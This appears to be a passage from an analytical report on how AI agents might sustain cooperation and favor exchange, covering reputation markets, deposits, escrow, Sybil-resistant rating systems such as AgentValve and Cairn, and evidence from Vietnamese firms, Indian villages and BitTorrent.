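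Selling a name breaks the assumption that the same players meet again, but it can also encourage an operator to cooperate until it leaves the market. An operator that is about to leave has no future favors to lose, so it would normally refuse the last requests it gets. If it can sell its name, it has a reason to keep a good record until it leaves. The economist Steven Tadelis studied markets in which firms trade names without their customers noticing. He found that the prospect of a sale can give an owner near retirement the same incentives as a young one.

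An established name might sell for the value of skipping the hazing periods described in the previous section. Suppose each agent has one partner and every new partnership opens with five periods without favors. If v = 7, c = 1 and δ = 0.99, a buyer that takes over an established name skips those periods and gains about 1.1 in present value. The departing operator would save 1 by refusing its last request but would lose a sale worth about 1.1, so it helps. If newcomers could start at full cooperation, an old name would be worth nothing and the departing operator would refuse.

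The buyer of a good name may be worse than the seller. In Tadelis's models, good names can go to bad firms as well as good ones. A good firm is more likely to keep a good name intact, which raises the price it will pay, but it can also build its own name more easily, which lowers that price. An incompetent or dishonest firm may therefore bid more. This is especially dangerous if a name earned through many small favors gives access to a very valuable one. Hu and colleagues note that an agent could build a record of small transactions within hours and then exploit it in a single large one.

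Partners who can see when a name is sold could protect themselves from a bad buyer by treating the name as new. But the buyer would then have to go through the opening like any other newcomer, so it would pay nothing for the name, and the departing owner would have no reason to grant the last requests it receives.

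## Reputation, deposits and credit limits as substitutes for a lasting identity

An operator that cheats and then drops its agent's name loses any business that name brought in. But customers also entrust more to a well-regarded agent, so it has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, models which effect is stronger and how a deposit changes the comparison.

### Why a better reputation can tempt

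In the model, an agent's record has a level F (how good its ratings are) and a maturity M (how much evidence supports them), both between 0 and 1. Together they determine v(F, M), the volume of business customers entrust to the agent each period. (In this section v is a volume, not the value of a favor.) The paper's numerical examples use v = √(F × M), so an agent with perfect ratings but almost no history gets little business.

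Each period, the agent either works honestly or cheats. Honest work earns a fee f on the volume, and the agent also decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. A cheat takes a share θ of the volume at once, pays a re-entry cost and starts again under a new name with a poor record. In the examples, f is 0.06 and θ is 0.7, so an honest agent earns 6 cents on each dollar entrusted to it, and a cheat takes 70 cents. Re-entry costs 0.05, and a new name starts with F and M at 0.01.

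In favor exchange, an agent that refuses a favor saves the same amount c however good its record is, so more future business always gives it a stronger reason not to refuse. Here, a better record also increases the gain from cheating.

The comparison is simplest in the limit where reputation changes very slowly, so that an honest agent keeps its present volume forever. With a discount factor β (the δ of earlier sections), each unit of volume is worth f/(1 − β) to an honest agent and θ to a cheat. A better reputation therefore increases the temptation to cheat if

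θ(1 − β) > f.

With the paper's numbers, this is true when β is below about 0.914.

Suppose β is 0.9. An agent with the highest volume, 1, can expect 0.6 from honest work. If it cheats, it gets 0.7, pays 0.05 to re-enter and earns about 0.005 under its new name, a total of about 0.655, so it cheats. An agent with a volume of 0.2 can expect 0.12 from honest work and 0.095 from cheating. The fixed cost of re-entry deters the small agent but not the large one. Honest work and cheating have the same expected payoff at a volume of about 0.45.

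The limiting case, in which ratings never change, probably makes honesty look too attractive for the highest-rated agents. It leaves out the cost of quality, because agents have no reason to spend on quality if their ratings are fixed. In the paper's examples, an agent has to spend 0.125 per period on quality to keep a perfect score, while its fees are at most 0.06. In the limiting case, an agent that cheats can also never rebuild its reputation.

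But the model assumes naive customers, who entrust the most to the agents with the best records even when those agents have the strongest reason to cheat. Customers who understood these incentives would limit what they put at risk.

### Closing a name or leaving it damaged

After an agent cheats, a platform can make it start again under a new name, or record a bad rating and let it continue. *Tempting the Agent* finds that a forced restart deters established agents more than a bad rating does.

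Suppose F and M are both 0.9, and each period's rating and activity count for a tenth of the record. If the agent cheats and gets the worst possible rating, F falls to 0.81 and M rises slightly, because the deal adds to its history. Its volume falls only from 0.9 to about 0.86, whereas under a new name it would be 0.01. A single theft therefore has little effect under an average score, but under a trigger strategy it ends cooperation permanently.

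Free new names can still do harm. A forced restart adds deterrence by closing the old name, since an agent that could choose would keep whichever name was worth more. The paper's proof compares the two rules while holding the value of future business fixed. In its numerical solutions, where that value adjusts, a forced restart still generally leaves fewer states in which an agent gains by cheating.

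### What a deposit does

A stake is a deposit that an agent forfeits if it is caught cheating. In the model, the stake is a fixed share of the entrusted volume. With a 10% stake, a cheat keeps 60 cents of each entrusted dollar instead of 70. An honest agent forfeits nothing, but it cannot use the locked-up money elsewhere, which costs it an amount *a* per unit per period.

The table shows the share of all combinations of F and M in which cheating pays. These unpublished figures are calculated from the paper's formula for the slow limit, with its values for the other parameters and a = 0.02.

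| Discount factor (β) | No stake | Stake of 10% of volume | Stake of 30% of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 93% | 89% | 59% |
| 0.85 | 89% | 81% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the paper's numerical solutions of the full model, the share of states in which an agent gains by cheating also generally falls as the stake rises, and it is lower when agents are more patient.

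A stake deters cheating less well when locking up capital is expensive. An additional dollar of stake costs an honest agent a per period, or a/(1 − β) in present value, while a cheat loses the dollar only once. If a is greater than 1 − β, the additional dollar costs a well-regarded honest agent more than it costs a cheat, so the temptation to cheat rises.

For example, when β is 0.96 and a is 0.05, raising the stake from zero to 20% of volume lowers the value of honest work from 1.50 to 1.25 and the value of cheating from 0.66 to 0.46, for an agent with a volume of 1. The advantage of honesty shrinks from 0.84 to 0.79, but the agent still works honestly. *Tempting the Agent* proves for the slow limit that a larger stake never adds states in which cheating is worth more than honest work, provided that a is below the fee f. The paper leaves open the case in which locking up the stake costs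 more than the agent earns in fees, where honest work would lose money and a larger stake might cause cheating.

Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. An agent that must lock up more capital for each additional customer gains less from a better reputation, so it spends less on quality. A platform can reduce both problems by paying interest on stakes.

In favor exchange, a stake would work like the outside penalty γ in Çelebi's model. In the first example there, a tenth interchangeable partner was worth only 0.55 in future favors, less than the 1 lost by helping it. Suppose each agent makes a separate deposit for every partner and forfeits it by refusing a request. If locked capital costs 0.1% per period, a deposit of 0.50 is enough to keep the tenth partner. At 0.5% the deposit has to be 0.89, and locking it up uses about four-fifths of what the tenth partner adds. At 1%, which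 equals 1 − δ in that example, the deposit would cost far more than the partner is worth. Like greater patience, deposits cannot raise the number of partners above 11. (These figures, too, are calculated from the model.)

Somebody also has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit, because it should not lose its money if it was unable to help.

### Escrow

Escrow lets a third party decide whether a provider gets paid. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, a client pays for a task in advance into an escrow account. Once the provider submits its work, an evaluator either releases the money to the provider or returns it to the client. Neither side needs a good reputation, since the provider cannot take the money without delivering the work and the client cannot withhold it. But both depend on the evaluator's honesty and competence.

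Evaluation is also too expensive for small purchases. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators' fees and minimum charges, such as $1.00, are far larger than a typical agent payment of $0.01. Escrow therefore suits occasional large jobs better than small purchases such as an hour of a data feed. Escrow also requires something to hold, so two agents that exchange favors without payment would have to lodge deposits, which brings back the cost of locked capital.

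### Which reputation rules can resist false names

Ratings need no capital, but an operator with many names can rate itself. No symmetric rule can prevent this, as the previous section explained. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, also proved that some asymmetric rules resist Sybil identities, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes.

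An asymmetric rule starts from particular names, such as the agent that wants to know whom to trust. One example is *maximum flow*, which scores a stranger by the most trust that can flow to it from that agent along all chains of partners together. Suppose the data agent trusts a partner up to 10, and that partner trusts the stranger up to 4. If this is the only chain, the stranger's score is 4. The score stays at 4 even if the stranger's operator creates a thousand names that praise it, because no trust flows from the data agent to those names.

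However, the stranger can pass on this trust. If it vouches for 100 of its operator's other names, each of them can also score 4, and the operator can cheat under one name after another. *MeritRank* (2022) shows that maximum flow and several similar rules are vulnerable to Sybil attacks of this general kind. It aims instead to limit what an attacker gains, which is called Sybil tolerance.

Whether a rule counts as safe also depends on how one measures the attacker's gain. In 2011, Seuken and Parkes studied systems in which participants do work for each other, which is close to favor exchange, and showed that rules with three particular properties cannot prevent "strongly beneficial" Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that this result no longer holds under a more rigorous definition of benefit, and sets out minimal requirements for rules that resist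 such attacks.

Anduin applies the idea of flow to payments, so nobody has to write a rating. It scores a new provider for a particular buyer by how much other customers of the buyer's existing providers pay the new one. An attacker can move money between its own names for little more than network fees. But to influence the buyer's scores, its false customers must also spend real money at the buyer's existing providers.

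Ramji and colleagues tested three versions on 66 million agent payments worth $6.1 million. For 23.6% of buyers, the best-performing version's top-ranked provider was the one they chose next, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard rule that recommends what similar customers bought.

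The true cost may be lower than 20%, because the attacker receives the services it pays for. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't own any of the buyer's existing providers. A provider with no customers in common with the buyer's existing providers gets no score, however good it is. This excludes newcomers, much as Çelebi's well-connected players turn down a player with few partners.

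### Limits on what a group of names can take

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses trust between agents to set credit limits. Each link in its network has a capacity, the amount one agent is willing to risk on another. A payment goes through only if the chains of links from buyer to seller have enough free capacity, and it reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the service. A good report frees the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller with a capacity equal to the payment. A bad report destroys the reserved capacity.

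The reservation stops one operator from using the same trust many times. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, the links from honest agents to a cheat and its four false names have a total capacity of 20. Honest agents cannot have more than 20 at risk with the cheat and its false names at once, no matter how many names the cheat adds or how much trust it declares between them.

AgentValve reduces the temptation that Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli describe. A seller who cheats can take only what buyers have at risk at that time, while an honest seller can use the same capacity again after each good report, so its income over a year can be many times its credit limit. AgentValve covers only payments, but agents that exchange favors could use the same rule by measuring capacity in favors owed. This would extend the chip schemes for pairs to partners of partners.

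Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 false names to a network built from Ethereum transactions and to artificial networks. Under two rules that add up everyone's ratings, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of names. Under AgentValve, it stayed at the limit, which a proof guarantees as long as the software works.

The tests of honest payments are better evidence of whether the system would be useful. The Ethereum network had 1,055 members and only 1,628 links, and 44 of 100 sampled payments could not have gone through by any combination of routes. AgentValve admitted 50 of the other 56 at its most generous settings. In artificial networks of up to 8,192 members with six outgoing links each, it admitted at least 98% of payments when a payment could use two routes of up to ten links. AgentValve would therefore block many honest payments in a young market but few in a dense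 one.

The simplest payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees, several times the typical one-cent payment in the Anduin data. Newcomers pay more. A new seller can get its first credit from a *TrustRoot*, an agent that the system's founders have designated as honest, by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the credit. The fee prevents a cheat from profiting by repeatedly buying credit and stealing the same amount, but honest newcomers pay it too. Everyone also depends on whoever selects the TrustRoots and sets their budgets.

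The limit caps what is at risk at any one moment, not total losses over time. A seller can build up more credit by serving buyers well and then cheat. If a buyer does not notice bad work before the reporting deadline, the system frees the capacity and the seller can cheat again.

Buyers can also abuse the system. They can reserve capacity and never report, which blocks other payments until the deadline, or destroy capacity with false complaints. With routes of up to ten links, malicious buyers can destroy at most nine dollars of credit between honest agents for every dollar they have paid to honest agents. Shorter routes would reduce this damage but block more of the honest payments.

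### Shared ratings backed by evidence

Credit limits cap losses but give little information about why a seller failed. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* presents Cairn, a shared record of agents' experiences with tools, data sources and each other. An agent looks up a service before using it and afterwards submits a score from 0 to 1, optionally with its reasons and measurements. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that most ratings in blockchain registries have no verifiable transaction behind them. It recommends requiring verifiable evidence of a transaction and limiting the influence of raters who share a source of funds.

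Cairn gives an unrated agent a score of 0.5 and marks it as having no evidence. A single rating has little effect. For example, the worst possible review lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, which keeps the record current when services change.

Fast forgetting also makes it easy to recover from cheating. Under Cairn's formula, an agent with ten fresh ratings of the lowest possible value has a score of 0.18. If nobody rates it again, its score rises to 0.44 after nine days. A new name would have 0.5 immediately. Cairn leaves agents with too little evidence out of its recommendations, but two fresh ratings at full weight are enough to pass the default threshold, so the hazing period is very short, especially for an operator who can supply the ratings.

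In the simulations, the record depended heavily on agents continuing to deal with partners that had bad scores. Cairn's F1 score for detecting persistent liars, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to partners' scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents strictly avoided anyone with a low score or too little evidence, because liars then received too few requests to generate new evidence against them. Trigger strategies require this kind of strict shunning, so they work badly with a record in which old evidence fades. Agents would need to keep their own logs of who had cheated them.

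Dishonest raters have little effect while they are a minority. As their number approaches that of honest raters, Cairn starts to flag nearly all honest agents as bad. A single operator with enough names can supply that many dishonest raters. Cairn lets anyone read its record but requires a key to submit ratings, so its accuracy depends on how carefully the central service gives out keys.

Bad reviews are also harder to find than good ones. When agents described a task and asked Cairn for suitable services, the service used for that task was among the first five results 72% of the time if its reviews were mostly good, but only 34% of the time if they were mostly bad. An agent that searches by task may therefore miss a warning about a service it already plans to use.

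### Binding agents to their operators

All these rating systems would be more reliable if each operator counted only once. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites Douceur's result that, except under unrealistic assumptions, Sybil attacks cannot be prevented without a central authority that vouches for identities.

Such an authority could verify the person or company behind each agent. *AI Identity* describes credentials that link an agent to its owner and leave a record of who authorized what. By contrast, many agents introduce themselves with "agent cards" that their operators write and nobody else confirms.

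Xia and colleagues warn that methods for proving that an account belongs to a unique human don't transfer to agents, which an operator can copy at almost no cost. Binding avoids this problem by counting operators instead of agents. A rating system would give an operator one vote even if it ran a thousand copies. Partners could also see how many partners an operator had across all its names.

The main disadvantage is the loss of privacy. If anyone can look up an agent's operator, competitors can see whose data a firm buys and how often it runs short of processors. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise for a national identity system in China. Each agent is linked to a legal identity that the government has verified, but neither its business partners nor the platform can see that identity. Only a judicial process can reveal the operator.

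Going to court is too slow and expensive for a dispute over an hour of processor time, so agents would still need a way to recognize a partner that had refused them before. Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each participant a single anonymous name per community, which would make this possible without revealing the partner's operator.

Binding also gives power to whoever issues the credentials. The issuer can exclude an operator from the whole market, and operators without recognized documents cannot enter. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish shared environments where several organizations have agreed on rules from open ones with no governing authority. A marketplace with agreed rules can require operators to be verified before they enter, but on the open internet an agent can only refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a credential.

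## Evidence from villages, traders, firms and laboratory groups

People already have a single identity that is hard to shed, as AI agents would under a credential scheme, so data on people test the theory where its assumptions mostly hold. The theory predicts that under bilateral enforcement, a player will keep only a limited number of interchangeable partners. It also predicts that when a link is not valuable enough to sustain favors by itself, a partner in common will protect it.

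### Favors in Indian villages

Jackson and colleagues looked for links protected by a common partner in data on who exchanges favors with whom in 75 villages in rural India. They measured *support*, the share of links that have such a partner, and found high levels of it. The more usual measure of how closely knit a network is, *clustering*, is the share of pairs among a person's partners that are themselves linked. Suppose a villager has ten partners who form five pairs of friends. All ten of the villager's links have support, but only five of the 45 possible pairs among the partners are linked, so clustering is 11%. The theory requires support but makes no prediction about the other 40 pairs.

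However, shared partners do not prove that anybody fears losing them, since people meet through mutual friends, and relatives and neighbors tend to know each other anyway. Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2021), in *The Local Approach to Causal Inference under Network Interference*, also warn that estimates can go wrong if researchers assume the wrong model of how people in a network affect each other. Their method compares people whose surrounding networks look alike, and they illustrate it with favor exchange in the setting Jackson and colleagues studied.

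Çelebi cites related data from 72 Indian villages with an average population above 900. Most people had at least one favor partner, and more than 95% had fewer than five.

This fits a cooperation bound of about four, but the fit is weak evidence because many combinations of values produce such a bound. In Çelebi's first example, either lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.93 or making partners more available is enough to reduce the bound from nine to four. Nobody has measured the villagers' patience or availability.

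Villagers may also lack time for more partners, because keeping up a friendship takes time. The favors themselves would take little more time in Çelebi's model, where a player does about 0.10 favors per period if everyone has four partners and 0.14 if everyone has nine. Software spends almost no time keeping up a relationship, so if agents that trade processor time also kept only a few partners, that would be better evidence for the bound than the village figures.

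### Firms without usable courts

Vietnam in the mid-1990s came close to the model's case of no outside penalty. McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, surveyed 259 nonstate manufacturers, and 91% of the managers said that courts could not enforce a contract with a customer. McMillan and Woodruff measured trust by the share of the bill that a customer paid after delivery, since the customer could keep the goods and never pay it. The average share was 38%. Customers got no credit in 47% of the relationships and paid the whole bill after delivery in 21%.

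Customers who could easily go elsewhere got less credit. If a manufacturer's main competitor was within a kilometer, its customers paid 13 percentage points less of the bill after delivery, and each additional similar manufacturer nearby lowered that share by almost one point. Çelebi's model predicts this effect of substitutability. The survey's results for the manufacturers' own suppliers were weaker. Manufacturers that could replace a supplier within a day got 11 points less credit from it, but those that needed more than a week got no more credit than the rest.

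This finding is a bad sign for cooperation between software agents. In *Private Order under Dysfunctional Public Order* (2000), McMillan and Woodruff argue that firms become less willing to cooperate in pairs as an economy develops, because new partners become easier to find. An agent that buys processor time can reach nearly every supplier as easily as a firm can reach one within a kilometer.

Trust also grew with time. After two years, customers got about 14 points more credit than at the start, as one would expect if partners begin cautiously. But relationships that started with more trust may have lasted longer. The firms were also wary of strangers. When McMillan and Woodruff asked firms what they would do if an unknown supplier offered a price 10% lower, 19% said they would refuse, and 53% said they would buy from the new supplier but also keep their current one.

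Manufacturers had visited the customer's premises before the first sale in 46% of the relationships. These visits were associated with about 10 points more credit after one year. A visitor can see how much the customer has invested in machinery, and such investment suggests that the customer does not plan to disappear. An AI agent has no premises to inspect, so a deposit or a verified operator would have to provide the same assurance.

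### How often other firms join in

The 12% of manufacturers that talked at least monthly with a customer's other suppliers also gave that customer 19 points more credit. They might have learned from these conversations that the customer was reliable, or the customer might have feared that they would report a default. McMillan and Woodruff used the age of the relationship to separate the two explanations, since information about a customer's character is most useful at the beginning. The effect of an early visit had vanished after four years, but the effect of these conversations was 23 points after one year and still 19 after four. They concluded that the threat of punishment accounted for part of the effect.

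The yearly estimates are imprecise, and a firm that has given credit has more reason to ask around about the customer. The effect appeared among manufacturers with 50 or fewer employees and for domestic customers, but not among larger manufacturers or for foreign customers. Local gossip probably could do little harm to a buyer abroad, and an agent platform's record would likewise do little harm to operators that do most of their business elsewhere.

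Other firms may hear about a dispute without doing anything. Managers tended to agree that if they had a dispute with one supplier, their other suppliers would find out. But Çelebi, citing McMillan and Woodruff's work in Vietnam, reports that only 19% of firms would expect third parties to punish a partner that cheated them. (*Interfirm Relationships* does not contain this figure. The 19% there is the share that would refuse the cheaper supplier.)

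McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Dispute Prevention without Courts in Vietnam*, found that firms were often willing to renegotiate with a partner that had broken an agreement, rather than punish it. This weakens the threat that a trigger strategy relies on, but it also keeps a good relationship from ending over one late payment.

Third parties played a small role in Romania too. Çelebi cites a study by Hendley and Murrell in which 254 Romanian firms relied on bilateral mechanisms 56% of the time and on third parties less than 11% of the time. Yet in the surveys that McMillan and Woodruff compare, 87% of Romanian managers said that courts could enforce contracts, against 9% in Vietnam.

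Courts may matter most before two firms know each other. *Courts and Relational Contracts* (Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff, 2001) found that in several post-communist countries, firms that believed in the courts showed more trust in new relationships. Working courts also encouraged firms to try new suppliers. An outside penalty would be similarly useful to two agents with no shared history, who have not yet built a relationship worth protecting.

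When buyers can easily switch sellers and courts don't help, someone may have to organize the exchange of information. In the United States, some buyers didn't pay their fresh-fish wholesalers because they could always find another one. McMillan and Woodruff describe how Neal Workman, an entrepreneur in Maine, set up a debt-collection agency called GoFish and realized that he could collect a debt only once but could sell information about the debtor repeatedly. GoFish began to supply credit information over the internet, which changed the industry. Trade associations don't always provide this service. In Vietnam, 47% of the surveyed firms belonged to one, but only 13% of all surveyed firms said that theirs gave information about who was trustworthy.

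### Blat before and after market reform

In the Soviet Union, people used *blat*, an exchange of favors through personal contacts, to get things that were in short supply. A lawyer might need it every week for food, dry cleaning, toilet paper and concert tickets. Alena Ledeneva based her account of blat on 56 interviews. Her interviewees worried that a badly judged request could end the relationship, and she found no sanctions from outside it. Çelebi uses her account as evidence that enforcement was mostly bilateral.

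Market reforms increased inequality and broke up many of these relationships. Some of Ledeneva's interviewees said that friends who became rich had dropped them. In a study of the Kyrgyz Republic, Kuehnast and Dudwick found that the networks of the poor shrank and that better-off people became reluctant to support even poor relatives. Connections still mattered for jobs, public services and higher education, but people with money could use cash to supplement or replace them.

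Çelebi's model reproduces this split when the rich can do favors more easily and can pay each other. Çelebi designed this version of the model with these facts in mind, so the match is not an independent test. Part of the change has simpler explanations. Once shops had goods to sell, people needed fewer favors, and the poor may have withdrawn because they had nothing to offer in return. But a general fall in the need for favors would have shrunk everyone's network, and Çelebi lists growth in the networks of the rich among the observed facts.

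The split happened among people despite family ties and old friendships. If Çelebi's explanation is right, agents with little compute are even more exposed to it, because they have no such ties to slow it down.

### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example of community enforcement is the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods abroad to agents who could have embezzled them. According to the economic historian Avner Greif, the merchants prevented this by writing to each other about how agents behaved and refusing to hire any agent who had cheated one of them. Merchants in Genoa shared less information. Greif argues that they relied on a legal system and on the threat that a cheated merchant would stop dealing with the agent.

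Greif also found little evidence that Maghribis did business with outsiders. He attributes this to the larger short-run gain from cheating a foreign trader, while Çelebi attributes it to members having no use for additional interchangeable partners. The rarity of outside business alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The historical account is in dispute. In 2012, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition of this kind existed, and that the Maghribis used formal legal methods to enforce agreements. Greif replied that many of the legal cases they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, where he maintains that courts played only a marginal role. The Maghribis are therefore a doubtful precedent for a platform designed to work without courts, because if Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the traders' letters worked alongside a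 legal system.

### Favors with hidden costs in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the values and costs that field researchers have to guess. Degan and colleagues tested their model of hidden costs on 194 randomly paired subjects in Canada. In each round, both players decided at the same time whether to do the other a favor worth 10. The favor cost a player 1 with probability 0.45 and otherwise cost more than it was worth. Each player saw only their own cost, and the two never had the low cost in the same round. Another round followed with probability 0.85. The four treatments varied whether the high cost was 11 or 15 and whether the screen showed the running balance of favors.

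Players did 53.8% of the low-cost favors and 10.9% of the high-cost ones. Degan and colleagues report an average efficiency of 63%, on a scale where zero means doing only the high-cost favors, the worst possible behavior. Two players who never helped each other would score about 40% on this scale when the high cost is 15 and 12% when it is 11. The session averages imply that players achieved roughly half of the possible gains over no exchange.

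Degan and colleagues also estimated which strategies best explained the last five matches of each session. Never helping accounted for 44% to 52% of behavior in three treatments and 19% in the fourth, where the high cost was 11 and the balance was displayed. Helping whenever the cost was low accounted for 15% to 42%, even though it is not an equilibrium, because a partner can always pretend that their cost is high. Chip strategies with one or two chips per player accounted for 12% to 39%. Displaying the balance raised their share by a little over 10 percentage points at either cost. AI agents could easily keep such a balance in their logs.

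A stricter rule requires a player who has reached the debt limit to return a favor at once, even at the high cost. When that cost is 11, the rule is stable and gives each player an average of at least 3.9 per round, while the stable chip strategies give at most 3.5. Yet Degan and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone used the stricter rule. They suggest that people dislike doing a very costly favor just to restore the balance. An operator could program an agent to follow the rule if its partner's operator did the same.

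### Laboratory networks

Each of those subjects had one partner at a time, so the experiment could not test whether common partners protect a link. Gallo, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (2023) by randomly assigning people to positions in a network. They set the payoffs so that one link was worth less than the cost of a favor but two were worth more, as in the triangle of X, Y and Z. The computer picked one participant at a time to either do a favor or delete a link. A round ended when no links remained or when everyone in turn had chosen to delete nothing.

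Participants deleted fewer links in the networks that Jackson and colleagues' theory predicts will hold. This is stronger evidence than the village data, because the participants did not choose their partners. But social quilts, in which the damage from a refusal stays local, did no better than other networks that the theory predicts will hold.

Participants cooperated most in networks where deleting one link eventually destroys every other link. These were the networks where the consequences of a refusal were easiest to work out. The ring that Jackson and colleagues rejected as too fragile is one such network. A designer may therefore have to choose between a network that people easily understand and one that survives a mistake.

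Network structure affected participants' decisions only after they had gained experience. In the first phase, their decisions depended mainly on their generosity, which Gallo and colleagues measured by how much each participant gave away in a separate game. Participants then practiced against computer players. In the second phase, network structure had a significant effect and generosity no longer did.

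Generosity will help a new market of agents through this early phase only if the agents' operators or developers build it in. Even before its first exchange, however, a program can calculate the consequences of refusing a favor in a complicated network. This deters refusals only if the program has enough information about the network and predicts that the other agents will make the same calculation.

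## The record of peer-to-peer file sharing

Peer-to-peer networks provide a large record of programs doing favors for each other. Their users download files from one another's computers, called peers, instead of from a central server. A peer that uploads a file gives up some of its bandwidth, and any other peer with the same file could upload it instead. Peers could also usually change their names freely. File-sharing programs resemble AI agents in these two ways, unlike villagers and firms.

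### Sharing without enforcement on Gnutella

On Gnutella, an early network, peers passed search requests to each other, and any peer with a matching file could answer. A peer that ignored a request lost nothing, because nobody could tell that it had the file.

Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, recorded the network's traffic for 24 hours in August 2000. Of 33,335 peers, 66% shared no files. The top 1% shared 37% of the files, and the top 20% shared 98%. Many shared files attracted no interest. In a sample of answers, 63% of the peers that shared files never answered a request, and the top 1% of them supplied 47% of the answers.

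Adar and Huberman could not see who downloaded what, so some of the peers that shared nothing may also have taken nothing. A third of peers did share. Selfish players would have shared nothing if sharing had been a real burden, so these users either lost very little by it or had other reasons to share.

Adar and Huberman feared that Gnutella would collapse. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* later used mathematical models to argue that peer-to-peer networks can work well despite heavy free riding. But *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) found that Gnutella's performance was getting worse.

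### How BitTorrent chooses whom to help

BitTorrent rewards peers for uploading. Its designer, Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, calls the method tit-for-tat, after the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did last. Users who want the same file form a *swarm* and trade pieces of it. Each peer's program works as follows:

1. It downloads a small *torrent* file, which lists a digital fingerprint for each block of data. A server called a tracker then sends it the addresses of some random members of the swarm.
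2. It tells these peers which blocks it has and learns which ones they have.
3. Every 10 seconds, it ranks the peers by how fast they have recently sent it data, and uploads to the few at the top.
4. It also uploads to one or two peers picked at random, whatever they have sent. This gives newcomers their first blocks and helps the program find faster partners.

All the peers it uploads to get an equal share of its upload bandwidth.

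BitTorrent resembles tit-for-tat, because a peer that stops uploading soon loses most of what it was getting. But Levin, LaCurts and colleagues argue in *BitTorrent is an Auction* (2008) that peers are bidding bandwidth for a place among another peer's top uploaders, and that each winner gets an equal share of that peer's upload bandwidth.

Suppose a peer can upload 24 kilobytes per second (KB/s) and has two upload slots, not counting the one it assigns at random. Three other peers send it 4, 8 and 12 KB/s. It sends 12 KB/s to each of the two fastest and nothing to the third. The peer that sends 12 could cut its rate to just over 4 and still receive 12. Against tit-for-tat, that peer would do best to cooperate in every round, but here it does best to send just enough to stay in the top two.

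Levin and colleagues propose that a peer instead divide its bandwidth in proportion to what it receives from each of the others. In the example, the other three peers would get 4, 8 and 12 KB/s. If the fastest cut its upload rate from 12 to 5 KB/s, it would get only about 7 KB/s in return.

Proportional shares also remove one reason to use false names. The original rule lets a user win several places at the same peer by bidding under several names, but under the proportional rule, a user who splits 12 KB/s between two names still gets 12 KB/s in total. The random uploads need a separate remedy, because a user with ten names can expect ten times as many of them. Levin and colleagues propose replacing them with a scheme in which newcomers have to start uploading as soon as they join.

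### A client that gives no more than it must

Piatek, Isdal and colleagues tested how much a selfish program could gain in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007). Using upload speeds from real swarms, they calculated that a peer sending 100 KB/s to each partner could cut this to 15 KB/s and reduce its chance of getting anything back by only 1%. A further cut to 10 KB/s would reduce the chance by roughly 40%.

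They then built BitTyrant, a program that looks for this threshold. For each peer, it estimates the lowest upload rate that will get the peer to upload in return, and the download speed it would receive. It starts with the peers that offer the most download per unit of upload and adds partners until it has used up its bandwidth. It cuts its upload to a partner by 10% if the partner has reciprocated for three rounds, and raises its offer by 20% if the partner fails to reciprocate.

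Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant and an ordinary program side by side in 114 real swarms, with the same upload limit. The ordinary program took 1.72 times as long to finish in the median swarm, and at least twice as long in a quarter of the swarms.

They also gave BitTyrant to every peer in a test network of 350 computers. As long as all peers still uploaded at full capacity, downloads became faster, because fast peers found enough partners sooner. But BitTyrant can detect when further uploading no longer speeds up a peer's own downloads. When fast peers limited their uploads to that point, the average download time rose from 314 to 733 seconds for slow peers, and from 108 to 190 seconds for peers that could upload 100 KB/s.

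Piatek and colleagues conclude that BitTorrent got most of its speed from a small minority of fast peers that uploaded more than they had to, and that it worked well because most people used the software without modifying it. One program, Azureus, ran on 47% of the peers they measured, so a few developers' default settings did much to determine how much peers uploaded. AI agents could have generous defaults too, but an agent that can write code might work out by itself how to give less, as BitTyrant does.

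In Çelebi's model, one partner can satisfy a request completely. A BitTorrent peer, however, can benefit from many partners at once because the download speeds they provide add up. Piatek and colleagues calculate that the fastest peers might need several hundred partners to download as fast as possible, although the suggested setting in Azureus, a BitTorrent client, was to upload to only four at a time. Agents that can split a large computing job among many helpers may likewise be able to keep more partners than Çelebi's cooperation bound allows.

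### Reputation through one intermediary

BitTorrent's rule gives peers no reason to keep uploading once they have the whole file. They might keep uploading if they expected to meet the same partners again. But Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2008) observed 14 million peers in August 2007 and reported in *One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads* that more than 91.5% of the pairs that met in one swarm did not meet in any other that month.

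Peers would therefore gain little from remembering their own partners for longer. However, some peers took part in so many swarms that 97% of all peers were connected directly or through one of the 2,000 most popular peers. Piatek and colleagues propose using these peers as intermediaries. If B has uploaded to an intermediary that has uploaded to A, the intermediary gives B a signed receipt, and A can repay B.

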